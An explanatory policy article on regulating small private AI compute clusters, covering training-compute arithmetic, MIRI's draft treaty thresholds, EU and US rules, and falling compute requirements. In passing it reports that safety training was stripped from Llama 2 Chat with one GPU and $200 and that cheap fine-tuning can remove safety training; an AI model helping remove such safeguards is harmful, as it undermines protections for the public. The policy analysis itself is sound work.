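# Regulating unregistered private AI training compute and verifying how it is used

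## AI chips, training compute and why small private clusters raise a separate problem

Compute governance is the regulation of artificial intelligence (AI) through the hardware that supplies its computing power, or "compute". Most rules and proposals target large data centres, where a few companies train the most capable models. Small sets of privately owned chips that appear on no official list have received far less attention, and most arguments for regulating compute apply poorly to them.

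A visual-effects firm with six employees could buy a server holding eight Nvidia H100s, a data-centre chip so common that researchers use it as a unit of measurement. If no law where it operates required disclosure, the firm could run the server in a back room without telling any authority. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) puts the power draw of such a server at 10.2 kW, about as much as nine average American homes. The firm might use it to render video, answer customers' questions with a model that another company trained and released, or train a new model from scratch. All of these jobs run on the same chips, so a visitor could not tell which one the server was doing by looking at it.

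### Chips, training and inference

*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, by Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, describes a range of processors from least to most specialised, from the general-purpose central processing unit of an ordinary computer to circuits customised for one specific algorithm. Graphics processing units (GPUs) lie in between. Engineers first built them to draw images, which requires repeating the same simple arithmetic across millions of pixels at once, and neural networks need much the same arithmetic. Sastry and colleagues use "AI chip" to mean high-end, data-centre-grade hardware intended for AI work. They estimate that such chips made up less than 1 per cent of advanced chips produced in 2022, and roughly one in 400,000 of all chips.

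The definition of an AI chip is a convention, though, and it changes. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, rely on the criteria in US export controls (total performance, performance density, and whether the seller markets the chip for data centres), which the US government has already had to revise once. They also note that many AI chips are general processors. Manufacturers sell some chips that excel at one AI task, but Scher and Thiergart think it may be "effectively impossible" to make a chip that can run finished models but can't practically train new ones.

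A neural network is essentially a very long list of numbers, called parameters, which are set by training. To train a language model, a computer reads text in small pieces called tokens, predicts each next token, measures how wrong the prediction was and adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this through the whole body of text. Inference is the use of the trained model to produce answers, with its parameters fixed. Fine-tuning comes between the two. It is a short further round of training on a finished model and typically uses less than 1 per cent of the compute of the original training.

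### How to count training compute

Engineers count compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as an addition or a multiplication. They measure a chip's speed in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). Pistillo and colleagues compare total FLOP to the distance a car has travelled and a chip's FLOP/s to the car's speed. The two are easy to confuse in legal texts because some rules limit the total compute used to train a model, while others limit the speed of a cluster, a set of chips that works as one system.

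For language models a simple rule gives the total. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, calls it the standard formula:

C = 6 × N × D

Here C is the training compute in FLOP, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens in training. The six has a plain origin. Passing one token through the network costs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how each parameter should change costs about four more. Inference needs only the first step, so it costs about two operations per parameter per token. (Some models use only a part of their parameters on each token, and then N counts only that part.)

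Suppose the firm trains a small model with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens, which takes 6 × 10⁹ × 2 × 10¹⁰, or 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. An H100 has a peak speed of about 990 trillion operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, however, and Sastry and colleagues assume that a training run uses 30 per cent of the peak. At that rate, eight chips deliver about 2.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and finish the run in 14 hours. A model ten times larger, trained on ten times as much text, needs a hundred times the compute and would take about two months on the same server.

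A server with eight H100s running at peak speed for a year performs about 2.5 × 10²³ FLOP. It would need about 400 years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold at which California's SB 53 begins to regulate a developer.

Which compute to count is less settled than the formula. According to Pistillo and colleagues, estimates usually cover only the final run of pre-training, the long first phase that gives a model its general knowledge, and leave out trial runs and later fine-tuning. Under the EU's AI Act, the total includes all compute meant to improve the model before release, including compute used to generate artificial training data.

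### Why regulators chose compute, and where the reasons weaken

Models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, and a developer can estimate how much compute a model will use before training starts, when nobody can yet test it. A regulator can therefore use a compute threshold to pick out the few projects that deserve a closer look and leave universities and small companies alone. Pistillo and colleagues recommend compute thresholds only as this kind of filter.

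Compute is a weaker guide to what a model can do at small scales. Sastry and colleagues report that AlphaFold 2, a specialised model that predicts the shapes of proteins, outperformed humans at its task with fewer than 10²³ operations, which the firm's server could supply in about sixteen months at 30 per cent utilisation. They also cite researchers who stripped the safety training out of Meta's Llama 2 Chat with one GPU and $200. Better algorithms keep lowering the compute that any fixed level of ability requires. A regulator concerned only with the most capable models at a given time can leave small clusters alone, because large ones will go on producing those models. But if the danger lies in an absolute level of ability, such as real help with designing a pathogen, the compute needed to reach it will keep falling towards what a small private cluster can supply.

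Compute is also easier to find than the other inputs to AI. Data and algorithms are files, which anyone can copy, while a large AI cluster holds tens of thousands of chips, draws tens of megawatts and fills a building the size of several football fields. Rahman assumes that nobody can hide such a site from satellites and grid operators. Smaller clusters are harder to find, even when they are much larger than a single rack. A cluster of 5,000 H100s draws about 6 MW, and Scher and Thiergart think a state could probably conceal one. Eight chips draw about 10 kW, which is as much as a workshop or restaurant kitchen might use.

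Chips are also easy to count. They are separate objects with published specifications, so an inspector who knows their number and type can work out what they could do. This helps only where the inspector is allowed in. It also works better for large quantities than for small ones, because many verification methods rely on random samples and approximate readings. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that a small violation can fall within their margin of error.

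A few companies control the supply of advanced AI chips. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes the large majority of the most advanced ones, using machines that only the Dutch firm ASML builds, and Scher and Thiergart count fewer than 20 relevant factories. A state that wanted to record every new chip could start at these factories. Chips are harder to track once they are sold, because dealers resell them, buyers go out of business, and an order for eight chips attracts no notice. Most users of AI chips rent them from a cloud company, which can ask who they are and cut them off, but a firm with its own server needs no one else's agreement to start a training run.

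Much of the literature deliberately leaves out small clusters. Sastry and colleagues propose five guardrails for compute governance, the first of which is to exclude small clusters, chiefly to protect privacy and avoid concentrating power. Baker and colleagues consider only uses of thousands of chips over several months, because checking smaller uses would mean intruding on modest clusters and even consumer hardware. They see this limit as a useful check on government overreach, but concede that a frontier model may be dangerous even if it doesn't run at scale.

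*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), which proposes tamper-resistant devices to enforce rules on AI chips, gives two possible reasons for exempting a small cluster. The cluster may be too small to do anything highly dangerous, or malicious actors may be able to get a similar amount of uncontrolled compute anyway. If the first reason holds, the exemption adds no serious danger. If only the second holds, the danger remains, and the state has given up on reducing it by restricting small clusters. The paper calls restrictions on small-scale computation "practically always largely futile" because people determined to run such computations can nearly always find some unrestricted hardware. This is a strong claim about enforcement with only a brief argument behind it, and the argument doesn't rule out restrictions meant only to make small-scale training rarer or slower.

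At least one proposal sets a much lower threshold. A draft international agreement published in 2025 by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in California, would require owners to register any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. Rahman calls it the most restrictive compute governance proposal in the literature, but it still would not require the visual-effects firm to register its eight H100s.

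### Hidden existence, hidden operation and hidden use

A register here is an authority's list of who owns which chips and where they are. Verification means checking that people follow the rules. It usually starts with the owner declaring what the chips are doing, and the verifier then looks for evidence that the declaration is true or false. Punishing a violation is a separate step. An owner who wants to evade these controls can conceal three different facts.

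The owner of a small private cluster may try to hide three things from an authority. The first is that the chips exist. If a firm bought its server second-hand for cash, the authority may have no reason to visit, and every method that begins with a visit fails. The second is that the chips are running. An owner may admit to having a server but say that it sits unplugged in storage or runs only at weekends. The third is what the chips are computing. In this case, the authority knows that the server exists and is busy, but the owner describes a training run as video rendering.

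An authority that knows only that eight H100s exist can work out that they performed no more than about 2.5 × 10²³ FLOP of 16-bit arithmetic in a year. If it also learns that they ran for only 100 hours, the ceiling falls to about 2.9 × 10²¹. Neither ceiling is evidence that any training took place. Scher and Thiergart describe a way of using such ceilings for large sites, which they call compute accounting. The operator logs what its chips did, the verifier checks the log, and the operator then shows that too few chip-hours remain for a forbidden run. For a small cluster, knowing that the chips exist may be enough if the legal limit is well above what they could perform. If the limit is low enough for the cluster to reach, the authority also has to find out how the chips were used.

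Researchers have made more progress on verifying how known computing hardware is used than on finding undeclared hardware, at least in theory. Baker and colleagues divide verification into checking that declared uses are true, that known data centres have no unreported uses, and that nobody has hidden data centres or large scattered collections of chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) addresses the first two. It proposes a device that records a cryptographic fingerprint of all data entering or leaving a data centre, so that an auditor can later demand the original data and compare it with the fingerprint. The paper places undeclared hardware "fully outside of the scope", which is reasonable, since even a perfect device on a known building's cable could not detect a firm's undeclared server elsewhere. Sastry and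 colleagues observe that finding a data centre does not identify the models inside it either, and that learning more would require owners to monitor and report on their own computers, which would reduce privacy.

### The questions for law and policy

The firm and its server raise three questions for a state. Can it restrict training on hardware of this size, given how many people own some and how little any one project needs? Can it detect such training, or at least the hardware? If it cannot tell harmful use from harmless use, may it forbid people to own or run the hardware? The last question is partly one of principle, because a ban would restrict the firm that renders video as much as anyone training a dangerous model. Better sensors would make the question arise less often but would not settle it.

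These questions have become more pressing in 2026 because people are calling on governments to slow AI development. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues respond to an open letter in which employees of AI companies asked governments to "pace" work at the frontier. They doubt that the benefits would outweigh the downsides, but they want the United States to prepare, and they list verification technology among seven areas for action. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, would require developers to report on the risks of the frontier models they use internally. Such measures address large, visible companies. As they become stricter, a determined developer has more reason to seek hardware they don't cover. Rahman therefore argues that rules on models should be accompanied by compulsory registration of clusters above a set speed or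 memory size.

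## Where the registration line is drawn

A rule on AI compute can set its threshold by the training run, in FLOP, or by the cluster, in FLOP/s or number of chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) treats these as alternative ways to specify how much compute makes a violation possible. They affect the owner of a small private cluster quite differently. A threshold on runs applies to what the owner does with the chips, so an authority has to learn what they computed. If the threshold is on clusters, the authority only has to find and count the chips, but the limit also applies to owners who never train anything.

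### Deriving a cluster limit from a run limit

The two kinds of line are related through time:

T = F / (n × p × u)

T is the length of the run in seconds, F its total FLOP, n the number of chips, p the peak speed of one chip in FLOP/s, and u the utilisation, or the share of that peak the run achieves. A regulator who wants to keep people below a certain F can rearrange the formula to n = F / (T × p × u) and choose a T so long that few people would attempt the run. Suppose the aim is to make a run of 10²⁴ FLOP take at least two years, or about 6.3 × 10⁷ seconds. An H100 working in 8-bit arithmetic has a peak of about 1.98 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, and a skilled operator might get half of that, so n comes to 16.

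Only p comes from a data sheet. Utilisation depends on the engineers, and T is a guess about how patient a violator would be and how long a run could go unnoticed. Because p rises with each generation of chips, proposals usually count H100-equivalents rather than chips.

A chip's speed also depends on the bit length of the numbers it processes. An H100 is twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so a limit in FLOP/s is ambiguous by a factor of two unless it specifies the bit length. US export controls avoid this by using total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies trillions of operations per second by the bit length. An H100 has a TPP of 15,840, whether calculated from its 16-bit speed (990 × 16) or its 8-bit speed (1,980 × 8).

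### MIRI's draft agreement

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) is MIRI's draft agreement. MIRI wants a coalition led by the United States and China to stop progress towards AI that is smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, possibly for decades, and accepts that the political will for this does not yet exist. The thresholds are so low because MIRI wants to stop new models from advancing at all. A regulator who wanted only to supervise the leading companies could set the line near the largest current models.

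*Article IV* of the draft treaty on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would require states to ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP and any post-training run (further training after pre-training) above 10²³ FLOP. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the state would report to an international agency before training began, supply all the training code and an estimate of the total compute, and give the agency's staff supervised access to the data. The run could go ahead if the agency did not respond within 30 days, but the agency could extend that period any number of times. It could also ask for saved copies of the model during training and order a pause if the model showed worrying abilities. Runs below 10²² FLOP would need no approval. The treaty's executive council could make exceptions by a two-thirds vote, such as for self-driving vehicles or medical technology.

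The draft's line at 16 H100s, which cost around $500,000 in 2025, supports these limits on runs. Clusters above the line would face more than registration, since Scher and colleagues would prohibit such concentrations of chips outside monitored facilities. According to the notes on If Anyone Builds It, a large data centre could stay in place and in private hands, with inspectors confirming that the chips did only permitted work or stayed switched off. The owner of a smaller cluster might have to move the chips into a larger facility and use them remotely. The notes describe this as not overly onerous, because cloud customers already work that way. That argument is less persuasive for a firm that bought its own server to keep clients' unreleased footage in the building.

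#### Why 16

Part of the case for setting the line at 16 H100s is how long a training run would take on them. Their combined 8-bit peak is about 3.2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, so at 50 per cent utilisation they deliver 1.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s and reach 10²² FLOP in about 7.3 days. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes two years. The notes describe these assumptions as "realistic but optimistic". With 16-bit arithmetic and the 30 per cent utilisation that Sastry and colleagues assume, the same chips would need 24 days for the smaller run and nearly seven years for the larger one.

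According to the notes, people with undeclared chips could feasibly reach the reporting threshold, but reaching the prohibited one would be "somewhat impractical". The notes describe the training that 16 H100s can do in a realistic time as probably posing minimal risk, provided that states also ban research into better AI methods. Without such a ban, the same 16 chips would achieve more each year as algorithms improved.

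The rule would affect few hobbyists, because very few individuals own more than 16 H100s. A few old games consoles would not reach the registration threshold.

MIRI also chose 16 chips partly because lower lines looked increasingly infeasible to enforce. According to the notes, data centres with 100,000 chips are easy to find, those with 10,000 probably are too, those with 1,000 are uncertain, and those with fewer than 100 may start to become quite difficult to find. A line at 16 is well below that level, and MIRI expects it to be challenging to enforce. The number is therefore a compromise between what MIRI would like to control and what it thinks a state could find, and the arithmetic doesn't show that danger begins just above 16 chips.

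#### What the line leaves uncovered

A registration limit of 16 chips helps enforce the ban on large training runs much more than the duty to report medium ones. Under MIRI's assumptions, a single H100 passes the reporting threshold of 10²² FLOP in about 117 days, so a limit on cluster size could put that threshold out of reach only if it applied to individual chips. For clusters below the limit, the reporting rule would therefore depend on owners' honesty and on informants.

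The ban on large post-training runs has a similar weakness, which the notes do not discuss. Sixteen H100s reach 10²³ FLOP in about 73 days at 8-bit precision and 50 per cent utilisation, or in eight months on the more cautious assumptions. A group could download a released model, train it further for ten weeks and break the treaty on hardware that nobody had to declare. Post-training often runs at lower utilisation than pre-training, so the run would probably take longer, but still far less than two years.

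The treaty would let its international agency revise the definition, and the notes mention 8 H100-equivalents as a possible lower line. Halving the number of chips would only double the training time, to about 15 days for 10²² FLOP and four years for 10²⁴. The exact wording of the lower line would also matter. A rule covering clusters of eight or more chips would require the visual-effects firm to give up sole control of its server, while a rule covering only clusters of more than eight would exempt the firm until it bought a ninth chip.

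MIRI also considered people who buy chips one at a time and assemble them later. States would make a "reasonable effort" to monitor sales of more than one H100-equivalent and to detect new clusters. The draft does not require every such chip to be registered, because MIRI expects few loose chips to remain once states have catalogued the clusters, and because whistleblowers could report new ones. For example, a state following the draft would try to detect the sale of an eight-chip server but would not require the buyer to register it.

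The notes also outline a staged version, in which states would centralise sites with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents in the first 10 days and those with more than 10,000 in the next 30, then move on to smaller sites as they got better at finding hidden chips. This would resemble the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which left underground nuclear tests legal because they were hard to detect. But owners of small clusters would have advance warning and time to hide them.

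### How other proposals compare

Koopmanschap and Barten examined eight proposals for international agreements or ways to verify them, and found that four set thresholds. One is MIRI's. The other three, all from 2025, are *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* by Aguirre. The table gives the figures that Koopmanschap and Barten collected. "Regulated" means licensed in *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human*, and monitored in MIRI's proposal.

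| Proposal | Ban on runs above (FLOP) | Ban on clusters above (FLOP/s) | Regulated runs above (FLOP) | Regulated clusters above (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ | none | none | none |
| Scher and colleagues (MIRI) | 10²⁴; 10²³ for post-training | none | 10²² | 16 H100s |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ | 10¹⁹ | 10²⁵ | 10¹⁷ |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ | 10²⁰ | 10²⁵ | 10¹⁸ |

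Miotti and colleagues would start licensing hardware at 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, which in 16-bit arithmetic is about 100 H100s, or roughly six times MIRI's chip threshold. Aguirre would start at 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, which is about 1,000 H100s, or roughly sixty times MIRI's threshold. Both would start licensing training runs at 10²⁵ FLOP, a thousand times the level at which MIRI would require reporting and ten times the level at which it would ban a run.

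Dividing a run limit by the matching cluster limit gives the time a cluster just under its limit would need to exceed the run limit at peak speed. For Miotti and colleagues, 10²⁵ divided by 10¹⁷ gives 10⁸ seconds, or a little over three years. The time is 116 days for Aguirre and less than four days for MIRI's reporting threshold. A cluster just under the limit can therefore exceed the run limit soonest under the proposal with the strictest limits, because MIRI lowered its run limit further than it could lower its hardware limit. To give the 10²² threshold the same margin as Miotti and colleagues allow, a state would have to regulate clusters above 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. That is about a tenth of the speed of an H100, and high-end gaming cards reach it.

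These comparisons treat speed as the only limit on a small cluster. Rahman's proposed register includes a memory limit meant to deal with training spread over many small sites.

### The law in the European Union and the US states

No country has adopted any of these proposals. Existing laws mostly use compute to identify models and their developers, at much higher levels.

Under Article 51 of the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities" if it took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train, which places it in the category of models with systemic risk. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model meeting that condition or of learning that it will. The provider may argue that its model does not belong in the category, and the Commission can also add models that fall below the threshold.

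In its July 2025 guidelines, the Commission uses a lower figure, 10²³ FLOP, as an indicative criterion for whether a model that can generate language, images or video is general-purpose. As a rule of thumb, a company that modifies another provider's model becomes a provider itself if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute.

The visual-effects firm's server could train a model that meets the 10²³ criterion. If the firm trained such a model and offered it on the European market, it would have to document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. These duties arise from supplying a model to others, so a firm that used its model only for internal work would generally fall outside them. The Act does not require the firm to declare its chips.

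California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, counts both the original training and later fine-tuning towards its threshold of 10²⁶ operations. It imposes some of its heavier duties, such as publishing a framework for managing catastrophic risks, only on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, uses the same 10²⁶ figure. Both laws regulate the developers of very large models, regardless of who owns the chips used for training.

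### Federal rules on hardware

The United States briefly had a federal policy of recording hardware. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed in October 2023, directed the Commerce Department to require companies, other organisations and individuals that acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster to report its location and total computing power. Until the department wrote its own definition, the duty applied to clusters in a single data centre with fast internal networking and a capacity above 10²⁰ operations per second, about the capacity of 100,000 H100s in 16-bit arithmetic.

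The order also set a reporting threshold for training runs of 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The lower threshold is a rare case of a government setting one that a single private server could reach, and it did so because it feared biological misuse. The Commerce Department proposed detailed reporting rules in September 2024 but never finalized them. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

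A week before the revocation, the outgoing administration issued a separate export control, the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule required licences worldwide for exports of advanced chips and of the parameters of unreleased models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025). The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the Commerce Department's export controls, never enforced the rule.

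The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) formally rescinded that rule in an interim final rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), released on 16 November and effective three days later. The new rule is aimed at companies that cannot buy advanced US chips and rent them abroad instead. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre that will supply a "significant" amount of compute to a company that is headquartered, or whose parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. China is the most important of these countries.

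"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). At 15,840 TPP per H100, that is 758 H100s. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives TechCrunch's figure of about 750.

For small clusters, how chips are counted matters more than the threshold number. The threshold applies to one data centre or to several "linked" ones, which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. An operator with ten linked sites of 100 H100s each could not count them separately if they all served the same restricted customer. MIRI's definition, by contrast, applies to chips connected in one cluster.

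The rule also applies after chips are sold. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) points out that if a foreign data centre later begins to supply compute above the threshold to a restricted company, its owner or operator needs authorisation, even though the chips are already installed. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that suppliers must obtain information about the data centre's checks on its customers. If the data centre will not provide it, the law presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use unless the supplier resolves the doubt before going ahead. Companies in the supply chain must therefore do much of the verification. This works less well for a firm that runs a server for its own use, because there is no outside customer to check.

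A different part of the rule, which can affect quite small shipments, now requires a licence to export advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whatever the end use. Recipients with headquarters in the United States are exempt, but the exporter must report those transactions to BIS every month. The US government will therefore receive a record of some chips that cross a border, but no comparable record of chips that an American firm buys and keeps at home.

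### The distance from a private server

The next table compares the main registration lines with the visual-effects firm's server of eight H100s. For limits on clusters, it gives the ratio between the limit and the server's capacity. For limits on training runs, it gives the time the server would need to reach the limit at peak 16-bit speed. At 30 per cent utilisation, the server would take more than three times as long.

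| Line | Level | Compared with eight H100s |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft, monitored clusters | 16 H100-equivalents | 2 times the capacity |
| Commerce rule of November 2026 | 12,000,000 TPP | 95 times the capacity |
| Executive Order 14110, clusters (revoked) | 10²⁰ operations per second | 12,600 times the capacity |
| EU guidelines, general-purpose models | 10²³ FLOP | 5 months |
| MIRI draft, ban on runs | 10²⁴ FLOP | 4 years |
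| EU AI Act, systemic risk | 10²⁵ FLOP | 40 years |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | 10²⁶ operations | 400 years |

The Commerce rule's threshold is about 100 times the server's capacity, and the revoked executive order's was about 10,000 times. The EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk is more than 30 times what the server can compute in a year, and the state laws' threshold is more than 300 times. A private owner could run ten such servers for a year and still be below all four thresholds.

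None of these laws requires a private owner to register a small cluster. Only Executive Order 14110 made possession of computing hardware itself a reason to report, and it applied to clusters so large that only a few companies could afford them. The EU's Energy Efficiency Directive sets a lower threshold, requiring data centres with an installed IT power demand of at least 500 kW to report on their energy performance. That is enough power for about 390 H100s, at the power draw of the firm's server. The reports cover matters such as energy and water use, not chips or what they compute.

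Malaysia may go further. Its trade minister announced in November 2026 that data centres would have to disclose their GPU imports as well as their power use, The Vanguard USA reported. That would be a step towards a national record of AI hardware, but the duty would fall on data centres, and a server in the back room of a six-person firm might not count as one.

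## What a small cluster can train, and how fast that changes

Someone who owns eight H100s is below every registration threshold described so far, including the 16-chip threshold in MIRI's draft. What they could do with the chips depends mainly on whether they are training a new model or changing an existing one.

### Training from scratch

Some AI research needs very little hardware. For *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained transformers, the type of network behind almost all current language models, with between 1.6 million and 29 million parameters, and compared them with an older design called the LSTM. The experiments went up to about 10¹⁸ FLOP, according to *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an essay from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends. One H100 at 30 per cent utilisation can do that in under an hour.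 Models this small are useless as chatbots, but comparing them gives some evidence about how to build larger ones efficiently.

Given enough time, a small cluster could train a much larger model. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens, which works out to 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP of training compute by the standard formula. Eight H100s running 16-bit arithmetic at 30 per cent utilisation would take about four years to perform that much computation. Sixteen H100s would take seven to eight months on MIRI's more optimistic assumptions (8-bit arithmetic at 50 per cent utilisation).

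The same amount of compute can also train a better model than it could in 2020. Epoch AI gives the example of gpt-oss-20b, a recent OpenAI model that used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but scores substantially higher on MMLU, a test of multiple-choice exam questions. A private owner would need good data and engineering skill to match it, so these times show only what the chips allow.

Memory also limits what a small cluster can train. Standard training methods need about 16 bytes for each parameter, because the chips must hold the parameter, its latest correction and some running averages. Eight H100s with 80 gigabytes each therefore have room for about 40 billion parameters, far fewer than GPT-3 had. Engineers can move some of this data to ordinary computer memory, but this slows training. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that memory matters but define their limit by speed, which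 they consider more important overall.

### Changing an existing model

Modifying a model takes much less compute than creating one because most of the learning has already happened. The number of parameters stays the same, but the model can be trained on far fewer tokens. Training a 30-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens takes 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Fine-tuning it on 10 million tokens, or roughly 10,000 long examples, takes 1.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, which is 1.5 million times less.

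Reinforcement learning takes more compute. The model attempts a task many times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Generating each token takes about two operations per parameter, and training on it takes another six. A million attempts of 5,000 tokens each, on the same 30-billion-parameter model, take about 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP.

The table compares these jobs, assuming 16-bit arithmetic at 30 per cent utilisation for the times. The costs come from MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, which puts a run of 10²⁴ FLOP at around a million dollars, or about a dollar per 10¹⁸ FLOP. That price assumes efficient use of newer chips, so renting H100s would probably cost more. It also excludes staff, data and failed attempts.

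| Job | Compute (FLOP) | Time on eight H100s | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune a 30-billion-parameter model on 10 million tokens | 1.8 × 10¹⁸ | 13 minutes | $2 |
| Reinforcement learning on the same model, a million attempts | 1.2 × 10²¹ | 6 days | $1,200 |
| Train a model with GPT-3's compute | 3.2 × 10²³ | 4 years | $320,000 |
| Train the 30-billion-parameter model from scratch | 2.7 × 10²⁴ | 36 years | $2.7 million |

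The reinforcement learning time is optimistic, because chips usually work less efficiently when they generate text. A gaming card with a tenth of an H100's speed could do the fine-tuning job in about 17 hours. Its memory is too small to train such a model in the standard way, but owners can compress the original parameters, leave them fixed and train a small set of added parameters instead.

Distillation also saves compute. A developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher", avoiding much of the compute needed to learn the same things from raw text. Epoch AI cites an early example, DistilBERT, which kept 97 per cent of its teacher's capabilities with 40 per cent fewer parameters and about 3 per cent of the training compute. The 3 per cent excludes the compute already used to train the teacher.

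#### Why MIRI limits post-training separately

Small modifications to a trained model can have large effects. According to estimates that Epoch AI collected, a single post-training improvement usually helps a model as much as multiplying its original training compute by 5 to 30. Early reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, gained about as much on science and mathematics tests as they would have from ten times the training compute.

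This is partly why a limit on new training runs would not be enough. In mid-2025, Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models that had already taken more than 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Developers have released many of them openly. A treaty could not stop people from using the copies they have, but it could forbid large modifications. The draft therefore treats any further training of a model that predates the agreement as post-training and bans it above 10²³ FLOP.

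A limit of 10²³ FLOP on further training would let a group add 2.5 per cent to the original training compute of DeepSeek-R1, an open Chinese model that MIRI estimates took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The general limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would let the group add 25 per cent. Even the lower limit is more than 50,000 times the compute used for the fine-tuning job in the table. It would restrict attempts to make an old model much more capable, but it would still allow ordinary fine-tuning, including the kind that removes a model's safety training.

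### Is 16 H100s too strict?

The largest training runs of late 2025 took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Sixteen H100s, running at half their peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic, would take about 1,980 years to complete one. Those runs have caused no catastrophe, so a critic can argue that MIRI's line is needlessly strict and that a treaty should permit anything well short of them. If the aim is to keep private owners 50 years away from such a model, and better methods cut the compute needed by a factor of ten, the limit could be about 64 H100s.

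MIRI would ban training from 10²⁴ FLOP, a threshold 500 times lower than 5 × 10²⁶. On its assumptions, 64 H100s would reach that in six months. MIRI agrees that current frontier models are not yet dangerous in the sense that concerns it. It still sets the threshold below the compute used to train them, because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model would need and because existing models may already be close to some dangerous abilities, such as automating AI research. It also expects an agreement to take one or two years to come into force, by which time 10²⁴ FLOP would train a better model than it does now.

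These are reasons for caution about the ban on runs, and they only indirectly support the number 16. MIRI doubts that monitoring clusters of that size would be reliable, but it notes that a two-year run would be longer than any before it and that somebody might detect it.

The choice between a limit of 16 chips and one of 64, a fourfold difference, also matters less than the pace of research. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold each year, progress cancels that difference in 15 months, and if it falls sixteenfold, in six months. The critic allows for a tenfold improvement in 50 years, but at the slower of these rates it would take about two years. Both limits therefore depend on a research ban like the one MIRI proposes.

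### How fast the compute requirement falls

Researchers disagree about the rate of progress partly because they measure different things. The lowest widely used estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which covers only the pre-training of models from 2012 to 2023. It finds that the compute needed for a given level of performance fell about threefold each year. Using updated data, Epoch AI gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 64 for that figure. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an online essay revised in February 2026, compares this estimate with two others and finds that they imply similar halving times of eight, six and seven and a half months.

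Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried to include more recent models. No single test works for long, because early models fail all of it and later ones answer nearly everything. They therefore combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests and gave every model a capability score on one scale. They then related the score to compute:

capability = k × log(compute) + b

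Epoch AI estimates that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of 6 each year, with a range of 2 to 50. The estimate depends on b, the quality of a model's methods and data, and k, how much capability rises with extra compute. When b rises, a developer can reach the same capability with less compute, and k determines how much less. Much of the uncertainty comes from k, which the researchers estimated from only 12 models, all from Meta's Llama series.

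MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates how quickly the compute needed to match a level of ability falls once one developer has reached it. This is closer to the concerns of a regulator of small clusters. For each of a series of scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten tests, the author identifies the models that reached the score with less training compute than any earlier model, then fits a line through their compute over time. The compute requirement falls sixteenfold a year on the median line, and about sixtyfold on an average weighted by the author's judgement of which lines are most informative.

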